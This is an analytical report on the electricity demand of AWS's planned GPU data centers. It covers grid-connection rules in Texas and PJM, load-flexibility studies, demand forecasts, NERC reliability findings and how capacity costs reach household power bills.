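FERC has little authority over the main Texas grid, so the state sets its own rules. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to new loads of 75 MW or more. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for the first study, show that they control the site and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in Texas.

The law also requires large loads that connect after 2025 to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency. Before cutting power to other customers, ERCOT can tell sites with enough backup generation that they must switch to it or use less power. Putting a data center beside an existing power plant requires approval from state regulators, who can impose conditions.

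Texas has done by law much of what PJM tried to do through its federal rules. GW Ranch avoids the connection process as long as it stays off the grid. If AWS later connects it, the campus will need a study, like any other large load.

### What Amazon and others have asked for

Amazon wants faster studies and fewer speculative requests ahead of it in line. It told FERC that such requests can delay other customers and make study results less accurate. FERC lists Amazon among the many companies that support clear deadlines, proof that projects are ready, or penalties. In January 2026, Amazon urged Maryland to shorten the time utilities may take to study large loads, according to *Amazon Urges Maryland To Speed Up Data Center Power Connection Rules*, AWS-supplied text published by The BayNet. Amazon also backed Pennsylvania's draft terms for connecting large customers.

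These positions serve Amazon's interests. A large company with land, money and permits can meet strict requirements more easily than a small developer. But utilities and consumer advocates also want to screen out speculative projects, because a utility that builds lines for data centers that never open may pass the cost on to its other customers.

There is more disagreement about what should happen when there is not enough power. RTO Insider reported that PJM's independent market monitor wanted large loads to wait in a queue until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them. FERC rejected the monitor's complaint in March 2026. Consumer advocates in Pennsylvania and Delaware told FERC that households should not pay more for less reliable service because of data centers that bring no new capacity nearby (Joint Consumer Advocates).

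The governors of PJM's states took a similar position in January 2026. They wanted PJM to hold a special auction for new power plants and charge the cost to the electricity suppliers of new data centers that neither bring their own capacity nor agree to power cuts.

The owners of PJM's transmission lines pointed out that many data centers start with a small load and grow much larger. A utility that studies only the first stage may find its lines too small a few years later, but one that builds for the full load at once may build too much.

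### How much load could the grid take with brief cuts?

Power grids have to be large enough for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so they have spare capacity most of the time. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new load could use that spare capacity if it cut back during the busiest hours.

The study used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that together cover about 95 percent of US peak demand. For each area, it treated the highest summer and winter demand in those years as the most the system could serve. It then added a constant new load and calculated how much of that load would have to switch off to keep total demand below those limits.

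| Share of the new load's yearly electricity cut | Equivalent hours at full power | New load the grids could take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 44 | 98 GW |
| 1% | 88 | 126 GW |

Most cuts would be partial, so they would spread over more hours than the table's middle column shows. At 0.25 percent, the new load would have to cut back during about 85 hours a year, for a little under two hours at a time on average. AWS's GPUs would need 10.3 GW, about a seventh of the 76 GW.

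The study gives a rough upper estimate rather than a plan. It ignores bottlenecks in the transmission lines within each area, but a data center needs spare capacity on the particular lines that serve it. It also assumes that enough power plants are available to meet the old peak at any time of the season, though some may be down for maintenance.

Norris and colleagues estimated that PJM could take about 18 GW of new load with cuts of 0.5 percent. But PJM expects data centers alone to add 30 GW by 2030, and the shortfall in its latest auction suggests that PJM has less spare generation than the study assumes. Brief cuts could help PJM connect the next few years' data centers sooner, but it would still need new power plants.

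In December 2025, the software company Camus Energy and its partners, including researchers at Princeton, studied the problem of local lines by modeling six sites in PJM. They estimated that 500 MW data centers could connect three to five years sooner if they accepted flexible service and brought some of their own capacity. Camus sells software for managing flexible connections, so it has an interest in that result.

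### Can AI computing be turned down?

The best-documented field trial took place in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. The company Emerald AI ran a mix of AI jobs on 256 Nvidia GPUs in a commercial data center and sorted them by how much delay each could tolerate. When the local utilities needed to reduce demand, its software slowed or paused the flexible jobs and left the urgent ones alone. This cut the cluster's power use by 25 percent for three hours while keeping every job within its agreed limits, according to *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo and colleagues, 2025).

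Google has done something similar in regular operation. It reduced machine-learning work during three periods of grid stress in Nebraska in 2024, and in 2025 it signed agreements with utilities in Indiana and Tennessee to do the same. Google runs much of its own AI work, so it can decide which jobs to delay.

The Phoenix trial used only 256 GPUs, which draw about 1 MW even at 4 kW each. AWS would have to control thousands of times as many. A 25 percent cut also may not be enough. In the Duke study, the new load could run at half power or more in nearly 90 percent of the hours with cuts, but it had to drop below half in the rest. Under SPP's interruptible service, a site may have to give up all of its interruptible power.

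AWS could make part of the reduction without pausing any jobs by switching its Rubin racks to their more efficient power setting when the grid is short of power. That would cut the racks' power use by about 16 percent, provided they weren't already on that setting.

For deeper cuts, a site needs batteries or its own generators. AWS already installs enough backup generators at its large campuses to keep them running in an outage, but air permits usually limit how often diesel generators can run outside of outages. The dispute over generators in North Carolina suggests neighbors would oppose using them more.

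AWS would lose very little computing time to brief power cuts compared with a delay. A site that opens one month late loses about 8 percent of a year's computing. If brief cuts took away 0.25 percent a year, it would take 33 years to lose as much.

The harder part is getting customers to agree. AWS rents out most of its GPUs, and it can pause a customer's training run only if the contract allows it. It already sells Spot Instances, discounted servers that it can take back with two minutes' notice, and it could use the same kind of contract for grid emergencies. But AWS has already sold so much of its capacity in advance that it may have few GPUs left to offer on those terms.

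## How much would this add to electricity demand, and where?

The 3 million GPUs would use about 0.2 percent of the world's electricity. If AWS put them all in the United States, they would use less than 2 percent of the country's electricity. Their effect on a single area could be much larger. One gigawatt of new data centers adds 0.6 percent to peak demand in PJM, the largest US grid region, but about 30 percent to peak demand at a small utility within PJM. Official forecasts probably include most of this load already, though their estimates of data-center demand vary widely.

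### World and national totals

The central estimate is that the GPUs will use 54 to 72 TWh in a full year. The best world totals for comparison come from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centers worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030, or about 3 percent of the world's electricity. In November 2026 the IEA projected roughly 1,000 TWh for 2030, assuming governments follow their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

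The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that U.S. data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 percent of a national total of about 4,000 TWh.

| Total | TWh a year | GPU plan as a share |
|---|---|---|
| World electricity, 2025 | 28,600 | 0.19–0.25% |
| World data centers, 2025 | 485 | 11–15% |
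| World data centers, 2030 (November projection) | about 1,000 | 5–7% |
| US electricity, 2023 | about 4,000 | 1.4–1.8%, if all the GPUs are in the US |
| US data centers, 2023 | 176 | 31–41%, if all the GPUs are in the US |

The planned GPUs would add electricity demand equal to 10 to 14 percent of the growth the IEA expects in data-center use between 2025 and 2030, a large share for one company's purchases from one supplier. The IEA also counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). The GPUs would need about a fifth of that capacity, although AWS may spread them over sites too small to be on the IEA's list.

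### How forecasters count data centers

Some forecasters start with the chips, applying the central case's method for AWS to all the AI processors they expect manufacturers to ship. The IEA relies heavily on this method for its world projection. In *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026), it expected consumption at AI-focused data centers to triple by 2030, even with shortages of chips, electrical equipment and grid connections slowing growth in the near term.

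Grid operators start with what customers have requested from their local utilities. PJM first forecasts ordinary demand with a statistical model that uses economic data and 403 weather scenarios from 1994 to 2024. It then adds data centers separately in 14 utility areas (Mooney, 2026, *2026 PJM Long Term Load Forecast*). These include Dominion's area in Virginia, AEP's in Ohio and Indiana, and PPL's in Pennsylvania, all of which have AWS data centers.

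The duplicate requests that lengthen the wait for a grid connection also inflate these forecasts. If a company applies to four utilities for a single 1 GW campus, and each utility gives the project a 50% chance and so counts 0.5 GW, their forecasts will together include 2 GW, twice what the company will build. Each utility's estimate may be reasonable, because it can't see the other three applications.

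*Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Brooks, Goggin and Wilson, 2026), by the consultancy Grid Strategies, adds that many regulated utilities have a reason to forecast high, because expected growth helps them justify investments that earn them a return. According to the review, US data-center demand will grow by about 90 GW by 2030 based on the sum of utilities' forecasts, but by only about 65 GW based on chip supply. The lower figure comes from a May 2024 report by the investment bank TD Cowen. Chip production has grown greatly since then, so 65 GW may now be too low.

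PJM has begun checking requests more strictly. In January 2026 it cut its forecast for the summer peak of 2028 by 4.4 GW, or 2.6 percent, Utility Dive reported. That is as much capacity as the GPU plan needs to add in 2028. Part of the cut came from new assumptions about electric vehicles and the economy. PJM now forecasts lower peaks until at least 2032 than it did a year earlier, according to POWER Magazine's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory*, but higher ones for the longer term.

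PJM also plans to publish a report every May comparing its past data-center forecasts with actual use. Boyd (2026), in *Load Adjustment Accuracy Report*, warns that the comparison won't be exact because the older forecasts may include other large customers. It should still help show how much of the requested load becomes demand.

### How far apart are the forecasts?

The US forecasts disagree widely with the IEA's global forecast. If 90 GW of new US data centers averaged 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, they would use 473 to 631 TWh a year. The IEA expects data centers worldwide to add only about 515 TWh by 2030.

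The IEA's US forecast is lower still. It expects total US consumption to rise by close to 2 percent a year until 2030, according to *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*. That is about 80 TWh a year, or 400 TWh over five years. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* says data centers should account for about half of the growth this decade. That would be about 200 TWh, so the utilities' forecasts imply two to three times as much data-center growth as the IEA's.

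The utilities' total is probably too high because it includes duplicate requests and projects that will run late. But 200 TWh looks too low. The AWS GPUs alone would use 27 to 36 percent of it if they were all in the United States, before counting Trainium chips or anything Microsoft, Google and Meta build. The 65 GW estimate would mean 342 to 456 TWh, a range that seems more believable than either extreme.

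### Is the AWS load extra?

The forecasts probably already include most of this demand, so adding 54 to 72 TWh to the IEA's 1,000 TWh would count many of the same chips twice.

A forecast based on chip shipments includes Nvidia's expected output, whoever buys it. While Nvidia's supply is short, a GPU sold to AWS is usually one that another company can't buy, so the AWS plan mainly affects where the electricity demand appears. By 2028 Nvidia may have more supply, and a large order could then lead it to make chips it otherwise wouldn't have made.

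Utility forecasts probably also include much of this load. AWS commits to buildings about two years ahead, so it had probably asked utilities for power for most of its 2027 sites before it announced the GPUs. Whether the chips come from Nvidia or Amazon makes little difference to the forecast.

The IEA's projection for 2030 rose by about 50 TWh between April and November 2026, and AWS added 2 million GPUs to its plan in August. The increase is close to what the whole plan would use, but this is weak evidence that the plan caused the increase, because the two projections may rest on different policy assumptions and the later one is a round number.

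The off-grid campus at GW Ranch is an exception, because the Texas grid operator doesn't need to plan for it yet. The campus's electricity use still belongs in a world total like the IEA's.

### What one gigawatt does to PJM

AWS has not said where it will install the GPUs, so this example is hypothetical. It uses PJM because AWS has many data centers there, including New Carlisle and a large cluster in Northern Virginia.

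PJM has to plan for peak demand, which usually comes late on a hot summer afternoon. It expected a peak of about 156.4 GW in 2026 and had 180.2 GW available to meet it, plus 7.8 GW under contract if needed, according to WDAD Radio. The supply above the expected peak covers heat waves and breakdowns. Expressed as a percentage of that peak, it is called the reserve margin.

| | Summer 2026 | With 1 GW more load |
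|---|---|---|
| Expected peak | 156.4 GW | 157.4 GW |
| Supply, including the 7.8 GW under contract | 188.0 GW | 188.0 GW |
| Spare | 31.6 GW | 30.6 GW |
| Reserve margin | 20.2% | 19.4% |

The new load lowers the margin by 0.8 percentage points. PJM would need about 1.2 GW of new supply to restore it, because the extra gigawatt of demand needs its own reserve.

The official margin was 26 percent, compared with a requirement of 18.6 percent, WDAD Radio reported. The supply figures in the table don't produce 26 percent, so the official number must be based on a different count of supply or demand. If it is right, PJM could have served another 9 to 10 GW of load before reaching the minimum, an amount nearly as large as the entire GPU plan.

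But PJM will need that spare supply for growth it already expects. It cut its forecast for the 2028 peak by 4.4 GW, or 2.6 percent, which implies a new forecast of about 165 GW, 9 GW more than in 2026. Demand in an ordinary summer in 2028 would therefore come close to PJM's all-time summer record of 165.6 GW, set in 2006 (PJM, 2026). PJM expects a peak of about 222 GW by 2036.

PJM's auctions for future capacity show the tight supply more clearly than the 2026 margin does. They cover later years, and PJM counts only the output it can rely on from each power plant when the grid is under stress, which is often less than the plant's full rating. The auction for 2027–2028 fell about 6.5 GW short of the reliability target. According to Utility Dive, the lower demand forecast reduced that gap to about 2.6 GW. Any new demand not already in PJM's forecast would widen it again.

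A 1 GW site might use less than its full gigawatt when PJM's demand peaks. If it used 0.8 GW, all these effects would be a fifth smaller. But AWS can't easily promise that, because PJM's demand peaks on hot afternoons, when cooling needs the most power.

A gigawatt is also a larger share of peak demand in a smaller area. The table uses peak-demand figures calculated from NERC's demand forecast and utilities' plans.

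| Area | Approximate peak | What 1 GW adds |
|---|---|---|
| US, Canada and part of Mexico | 930 GW | 0.1% |
| PJM | 156 GW | 0.6% |
| AES Ohio, around Dayton | a little over 3 GW | about 30% |
| NIPSCO, northern Indiana, without data centers | 2.3 GW in 2028 | 43% |

A local utility can import power from the rest of its region instead of building a power plant for every new gigawatt, but it needs enough lines and transformers to bring the power in. Without enough of them around Dayton, PJM couldn't supply a new campus there even if it had plenty of generation.

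### What NERC expects

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grids of the United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico. Every year it assesses whether each area will have enough electricity over the next ten years. The *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, published in January 2026, found that 13 of 23 areas could fall short. NERC expects summer peak demand to rise by 224 GW over the decade, compared with the 132 GW it forecast a year earlier. New data centers account for most of the increase.

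NERC calls an area high-risk if it misses its own reliability target, or if NERC projects that customers will lose power for more than 2.4 hours a year or go without more than 0.002 percent of the electricity they need. PJM, the Texas grid, parts of the Pacific Northwest and the Midwest's MISO grid are at high risk, Utility Dive reported. Most large AWS sites with known locations are in areas where NERC sees some risk.

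| Area | Where AWS has data centers or plans them | What NERC found |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | Virginia, Ohio, Pennsylvania, New Carlisle | Reserves fall below target from 2029 |
| MISO | Mississippi, other sites in northern Indiana | Demand outpaces supply, but fast-tracked plants could close the gap from 2028 |
| SPP | Part of northwest Louisiana | Shortfalls possible when wind is weak and many plants are out |
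| The Carolinas | Richmond County, North Carolina | Shortfalls possible in colder-than-normal winters |
| Pacific Northwest | Oregon | Shortfalls possible in summer and winter |

NERC based the assessment on plans from mid-2025, so parts of it are out of date. NERC noted that in newer forecasts for PJM and Texas, some large projects were slowing down or failing to appear in the near term, while requests for later years kept rising. The assessment also left out most of the new power plants that PJM, MISO and SPP have since fast-tracked.

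More recently, NERC found no high-risk regions for summer 2026, but analysts called this a temporary reprieve because they expect data-center growth to tighten supply again by 2030 (Larson, 2026, *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question*). In November NERC said that supply had also improved for the coming winter, even though it expected demand to rise in 21 of 23 regions (Skinner, 2026, *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*). It was still worried that parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England could run short if pipelines or power lines reached their limits during extreme cold (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*).

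### When data centers suddenly drop off the grid

Even with enough power plants, grid operators have to keep supply and demand balanced from second to second. If a large load suddenly stops drawing power, generators briefly produce too much, and the grid's voltage and frequency rise. If they rise too far, other equipment can disconnect automatically to avoid damage.

The July 2024 disturbance in Northern Virginia, which took about 1,500 MW of data centers off the grid, began when a lightning arrester on a 230-kilovolt line failed. Automatic equipment kept trying to switch the line back on, and the grid went through six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault briefly lowered the voltage nearby. Backup systems at many data centers counted the dips and, after three within a minute, switched the whole site to its own supply. Those sites stayed off the grid until someone reconnected them by hand.

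The wider grid's frequency rose only slightly, from 60 to about 60.05 hertz, but operators had to act to bring down the local voltage. The data centers may all have worked as intended. Their owners had set them up to protect the computers, and many had chosen similar settings, so they all disconnected at the same time.

A single campus could cause a larger drop. New Carlisle should eventually draw about 2.2 GW, nearly 50% more than the load that disappeared in Virginia. Its buildings probably have largely the same equipment and settings, so a fault on the lines feeding the campus could affect all of them. Data-center owners can reduce the risk by setting backup systems to tolerate more voltage dips and to return load to the grid gradually.

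NERC has since issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, requiring action on data-center load losses, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*.

AI training can also make a site's power use swing during normal operation, because thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results. If 100,000 GPUs each cut their power by 1 kW during a pause, the site's demand would fall by 100 MW almost instantly and jump back moments later. Under SPP's limit of 20 MW per minute, a change that large should take at least five minutes.

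Batteries or energy storage inside the racks can absorb much of the swing in power demand. Software can also keep the GPUs from speeding up or slowing down too abruptly, though this uses some extra electricity. Serving customers' requests usually causes smaller swings because the GPUs aren't all working in step. The problem may be hardest at GW Ranch, where the campus's own gas turbines will have to follow every change without help from a large grid.

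### Will supply fall short before 2030?

Brooks and colleagues think NERC is too pessimistic, mainly because it counts new demand at an earlier stage than new supply. NERC counts a data center once its developer has made enough commitments for grid planners to study it, but counts a new power plant only after it has finished its studies and signed a connection agreement. Using NERC's data, they found three regions that would be short of capacity in summer 2030.

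They then added plants still under study, reduced by the rate at which similar projects have dropped out. This correction is important because as many as 85 percent of projects that apply never connect. Enough plants remained to remove most of the shortfalls. Imports would help too, since NERC counts only those under firm contracts and regions often get much more in an emergency. During Winter Storm Uri in 2021, MISO imported more than 13 GW and passed 5 GW of it on to SPP.

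Brooks and colleagues conclude that if fewer new data centers were also built, every region could meet its summer peak in 2030 with enough in reserve. Some of the demand in utility forecasts looks doubtful. Planned hydrogen plants, for example, account for 8 to 9 GW, or about 20 percent, of the growth in large loads that Texas expects by 2030. The entire country had only 0.1 GW of electrolyzers, the equipment these plants need, running in 2024, and Congress has since shortened the deadline for the tax credit that supports the plants.

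Earthjustice, the Sierra Club and two other environmental groups commissioned the review, and they have an interest in showing that the country needs fewer new gas plants. The argument about double standards is still good. But the most reassuring result covers only the summer, and NERC expects winter demand to grow even faster. Neighboring grids also have less power to share if a cold spell covers several regions. PJM expects to have less to export in emergencies because its own reserves are shrinking.

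New plants and lines can also be late. NERC found that at least 390 of nearly 900 planned transmission projects were behind schedule. Brooks and colleagues agree, and call delays in connecting new power plants the greatest risk to supply.

The country can probably absorb the AWS GPUs, which need at most 10.3 GW, while NERC expects peak demand to rise by 224 GW. A shortage before 2030 is more likely in particular regions, especially PJM, where the auctions have already fallen short. The first effect would probably be data centers waiting for power, because utilities can refuse to connect a site until they can serve it. If PJM connected new data centers faster than it added power plants, households would face a greater risk of outages. PJM currently has no general rule that would cut off those data centers before households.

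## Who pays for the new power plants and lines?

AWS pays its own electricity bills, but other customers can still pay for part of what utilities build for it. This can happen if a data center uses less power than its owner promised, or if growing demand pushes up a price that everyone pays. PJM's market monitor estimates that data centers have added $29.4 billion to the cost of the last four capacity auctions. Special rates for large customers protect households fairly well from paying for unused power plants, but do little about rising market prices.

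### How the cost reaches a household bill

In Indiana, Mississippi and North Carolina, most utilities own power plants, and state regulators set their rates. A utility adds up its expected yearly spending on fuel, maintenance and interest, a share of the cost of its plants and lines, and a profit on its investment. Regulators decide how much of that total the utility may collect, then divide the amount among groups of customers, such as households, shops and large industrial sites. A new gas plant adds to the total until the utility has paid it off, which often takes 30 years or more.

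A data center usually pays for the substation and lines that only it uses. The cost of the shared high-voltage network is harder to assign, so utilities generally divide it among all their customers according to how much power each group uses, especially at peak times. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found in 2025 that customers in seven PJM states would pay more than $4 billion for projects approved in 2024 to connect data centers.

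In Pennsylvania, Ohio and Maryland, most power plants belong to companies that compete to sell electricity. PJM also pays these companies through its capacity market to be available when demand peaks. Household electricity suppliers have to buy enough capacity for their customers, and they pass on the cost.

Every buyer in an area pays the same capacity price, so new demand can raise what everyone pays for existing plants. PJM bought about 138,300 MW in its latest auction. If the price rose by $10 per megawatt per day, buyers would pay an extra $505 million a year. A 1 GW data center would pay less than $4 million of that.

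### When a data center uses less than it promised

Suppose a utility serves a million homes and builds a 1,000 MW gas plant for one data center. The plant costs $2.5 billion, or $300 million a year before fuel. The data center agrees to use all 1,000 MW, at a rate that covers the $300 million. These are round numbers for illustration.

| What happens | Data center pays per year | Left for other customers | Extra per home per month |
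|---|---|---|---|
| It uses 1,000 MW | $300 million | None | None |
| It uses 600 MW and pays only for that | $180 million | $120 million | $10.00 |
| It uses 600 MW but must pay for at least 85% | $255 million | $45 million | $3.75 |
| It closes and owes no exit fee | None | $300 million | $25.00 |

Households might not pay all of this. The utility could sell the spare power, and regulators could make its shareholders absorb some of the loss. But if regulators approved the plant as a sensible investment, they often let the utility recover the cost from its customers.

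A minimum payment protects households only while the contract lasts. If the utility pays off the plant evenly over 30 years, it will still have $1.5 billion to recover after 12 years. By then the data center's owner will have replaced the GPUs at least once and may no longer need the site.

### What utilities now require

Regulators in several states where AWS builds have approved special terms for large new customers:

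| Utility | Who has to sign | Minimum payment | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio | New data centers above 25 MW | 85% of the power they request | 12 years, including up to 4 years of build-up |
| Indiana Michigan Power | New loads of 70 MW or more at one site | 80% of the contracted power | 12 years, after up to 5 years of build-up |
| Dominion, Virginia (from January 2027) | Customers of 25 MW or more with steady demand | 85% for lines, 60% for power plants | 14 years |

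Ohio and Indiana also charge exit fees and require proof that the customer can pay. A utility can enforce these terms because they are part of an approved rate and a signed contract. They apply mainly to new or expanding sites, so AWS may have different terms for buildings where it had already arranged power.

Dominion's 60 percent minimum for power plants gives households less protection than the 85 percent in the example. If the data center used only 600 MW, the minimum would not increase its bill.

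In northern Indiana, GenCo rather than NIPSCO itself will own the plants for Amazon, which should keep their cost out of household rates. How well this works depends partly on how much Amazon would owe if it used its option to halve the contract after GenCo started building.

Smaller utilities tend to use individual contracts with large customers, which are generally confidential (Riu, Patel and colleagues, *Tailored for Scale*, 2025), so outsiders often can't check them. Public rates are easier to judge, but regulators may take years to update them, and costs can change a lot in that time.

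### What has happened to capacity prices?

PJM's capacity price rose more than ninefold in the July 2024 auction, from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt per day. It has been above $300 in every auction since, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

| Auction | Year covered, from June | Price per MW per day | Total | Monitor's estimate for data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
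| July 2024 | 2025–2026 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| July 2025 | 2026–2027 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| December 2025 | 2027–2028 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| July 2026 | 2028–2029 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

The last column comes from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. S&P Global (2026) also reported the first figure, and Utility Dive reported the last figure and the four-auction total of $29.4 billion. The July 2025 figure is that total minus the figures for the other three auctions.

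Households may pay less than the full amounts in the table. PJM notes that some suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts, which shield them from the auction price. After the July 2025 auction, PJM expected some customers' bills to rise by 1.5 to 5 percent, according to Energy Central.

The last three auctions ended at a price cap that PJM had agreed with the governors of its states. PJM estimates that without the cap, the July 2026 auction would have cost customers $29.7 billion, $13.3 billion more than it did, and secured only 77 MW of extra capacity. But PJM also warns that a low cap can discourage investment in new plants. The cap covers four auctions, according to the American Public Power Association, so it should apply to one more.

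That auction was due in December 2026. In November, consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay it until PJM had removed data centers from the demand forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They argued that going ahead could needlessly cost customers billions of dollars.

### How good is the monitor's estimate?

Monitoring Analytics reruns each auction without data-center demand and compares the total cost with the actual cost. It excludes both the data centers already running and those PJM expects by the year the auction covers.

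In the December 2025 auction, forecast data centers raised prices by 61 percent, while existing and committed ones raised them by only 4 percent, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). So customers are mostly paying for capacity to serve data centers that don't exist yet, and some may never open.

Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) estimates that data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale cost of power through the capacity market in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, a home that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $105 more a year, or $9 a month, if its supplier passed on the full amount.

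Data centers aren't responsible for all of the recent increase in power costs. PJM's total wholesale cost rose 46 percent from the same months of 2025, to $116.53 per megawatt-hour. About two-thirds of the increase came from the price of energy itself, which was especially high in January, when a winter storm hit the region. The monitor's $10.48 figure excludes any effect data centers had on energy or transmission costs, so the full effect of data centers could be larger.

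The method's main weakness is that it holds the supply of power plants fixed. If data centers had never come to PJM, prices would have been lower and some old plants might have closed, which would have pushed prices back up. The estimate therefore probably overstates how much customers would have saved without data centers. But the price cap held down the actual cost of the last three auctions, so the estimated effect of data centers is smaller than it would have been without a cap.

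PJM also blames slow growth in supply. In July 2025, more than 46,000 MW of approved power plants were still unbuilt, many of them held up by permits, supply chains or costs, according to PJM (2025). The latest auction brought in only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades, even though the price was 11 times its level before July 2024. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by New Jersey, adds that investors are wary because they don't know how many data centers will be built or how PJM will change its rules.

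SemiAnalysis puts more of the blame on PJM. It estimates that errors in PJM's model will have cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and calls the capacity market poorly designed. SemiAnalysis sells its own grid model, but its criticism could still be right. PJM's rules decide how much capacity customers have to buy, so a mistake there would raise costs even without data-center growth.

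These objections are mostly about who is to blame. Data centers still account for nearly all of the recent growth in demand. They make up nearly 5,100 MW of the 5,250 MW that PJM added to its peak forecast for the December 2025 auction (PJM, 2025). The monitor's figures are a reasonable guide to how much that demand costs while supply is slow to respond.

The US Energy Information Administration modeled very fast data-center growth and found that wholesale energy prices in north Texas could be 79 percent above its main forecast in 2027. In most regions, including PJM, they would be only 4 to 5 percent higher, according to Energy Central's *Data center demand spike could drive 79% ERCOT North price hike*. These figures do not include capacity prices, which are the larger concern in PJM.

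### What Amazon promised the White House

On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy "new or otherwise additive" power generation to meet their needs, according to the American Public Power Association. They also agreed to pay for all the grid upgrades their data centers require and to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, according to the Dallas Express.

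The pledge is voluntary (SiliconANGLE, *Big tech companies sign Trump’s voluntary pledge to protect Americans*, 2026), so a household could not use it to challenge a higher bill. The promises become enforceable only when a company puts them into a contract with a utility or regulators write them into a rate.

Amazon's contracts show that the pledge's wording is open to interpretation. The gas plants in Indiana are clearly new, but Amazon's nuclear contracts, one of which predates the pledge, are mostly for power from reactors that were already running. Amazon could argue that this power is "otherwise additive" because the contracts help keep the reactors open, but others could reject that argument.

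Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that companies can't keep the pledge in PJM under its current rules. Even a data center that pays for all its own capacity raises the auction price for everyone else. Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own power plants, and wants PJM to hold a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, for those that can't. Households would then stop competing with data centers for the same capacity.

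In August 2026, PJM proposed a less strict approach, asking federal regulators to approve a special auction to fill its capacity shortfall (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). PJM said the plan would succeed only if states protected their retail customers from having costs shifted onto them. PJM can decide which suppliers to charge, but states decide how utilities divide those charges among their customers.

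### Do Amazon's data centers cover their costs?

Amazon says data centers pay for the new power plants and lines they need, and sometimes pay more than it costs to serve them. Its main evidence is a study by Riu and colleagues at the consultancy E3. Amazon paid for the study, supplied much of the data and reviewed the analysis before publication. E3 says the conclusions are its own.

Riu and colleagues studied Amazon data centers served by four utilities: Pacific Gas & Electric in California, Umatilla Electric Cooperative in Oregon, Dominion in Virginia and Entergy in Mississippi. For each, they estimated how much Amazon would pay the utility in a year and subtracted the extra cost of serving the site. They found that no utility lost money on these sites and that the surplus averaged $33,500 per megawatt in 2025, or about $3.4 million for a 100 MW data center.

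They also tested 2030, when utilities would need new plants to serve the load. The surplus was $60,650 per megawatt if new gas plants met all the demand, and $33,250 if the utility built an equal amount of solar as well. But they acknowledge that new plants have become more expensive since the analysis, and that different inputs could change the results significantly.

Riu and colleagues studied each data center by itself, which is the biggest limitation of their work. A hundred 100 MW sites affect the price of power in a region, even though a single one has almost no effect. Riu and colleagues acknowledge that growing demand can raise costs for everyone until supply catches up, even if each data center pays its fair share, and that they left this effect out.

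The Amazon study and the monitor's estimate can therefore both be right. The surplus is also much smaller than the monitor's estimate. If 30 GW of data centers in PJM each produced a surplus of $33,500 per megawatt, utilities would have about $1 billion a year to lower other customers' rates. The monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the cost of the latest auction, which covers one year, to data centers. This comparison is rough because only one of the four utilities in the study is in PJM, but the gap is large.

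E3 also studied data centers as a group, for the Virginia legislature's research commission. In 2024 the commission concluded that data centers were paying the full cost of their service at the time, but that their growth would probably raise other customers' costs. It estimated that a typical Dominion household could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month by 2040, before inflation. This study is more useful than the Amazon study for judging a plan as large as 3 million GPUs because it includes the new plants and lines that all the data centers together would need.

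Amazon makes its strongest claim about Mississippi, where it says its data center will make household bills 16 percent lower than they would otherwise have been (Amazon). Entergy Mississippi's chief executive says Amazon will fund nearly half of the grid improvements that would otherwise have raised household bills. The utility now expects rates to rise by 3 to 4 percent a year instead of 8 to 10 percent, according to Riu and colleagues.

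Those savings are plausible because Entergy had many old plants to replace and few new customers to share the cost. But the 16 percent is relative to hypothetical bills, which depend on what Entergy would have built without Amazon, and Entergy earns a return on what it builds.

In December 2025, US senators investigating data centers and power bills accused technology companies of paying "lip service" to covering their energy costs, because utilities build the cost of grid expansions into everyone's rates, according to TechRadar's *Tech companies have paid lip service*. Customers do share the cost of shared lines, but that doesn't show they are worse off overall, because a data center also helps pay for existing lines.

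### When a large customer lowers rates

A utility's existing plants and lines cost roughly the same however much customers use them. If a new customer pays more than it adds to the utility's costs, the difference can help pay for that equipment, and other customers' rates can fall.

If the utility in the earlier example already has enough spare power plants, the data center still pays $300 million a year, but the utility spends only $100 million a year on new equipment for it. The other $200 million can go toward existing costs, saving each of the million homes about $17 a month. If the utility instead needs new plants and lines costing $450 million a year and charges the data center the same $300 million, the homes cover the remaining $150 million, and each pays $12.50 a month more.

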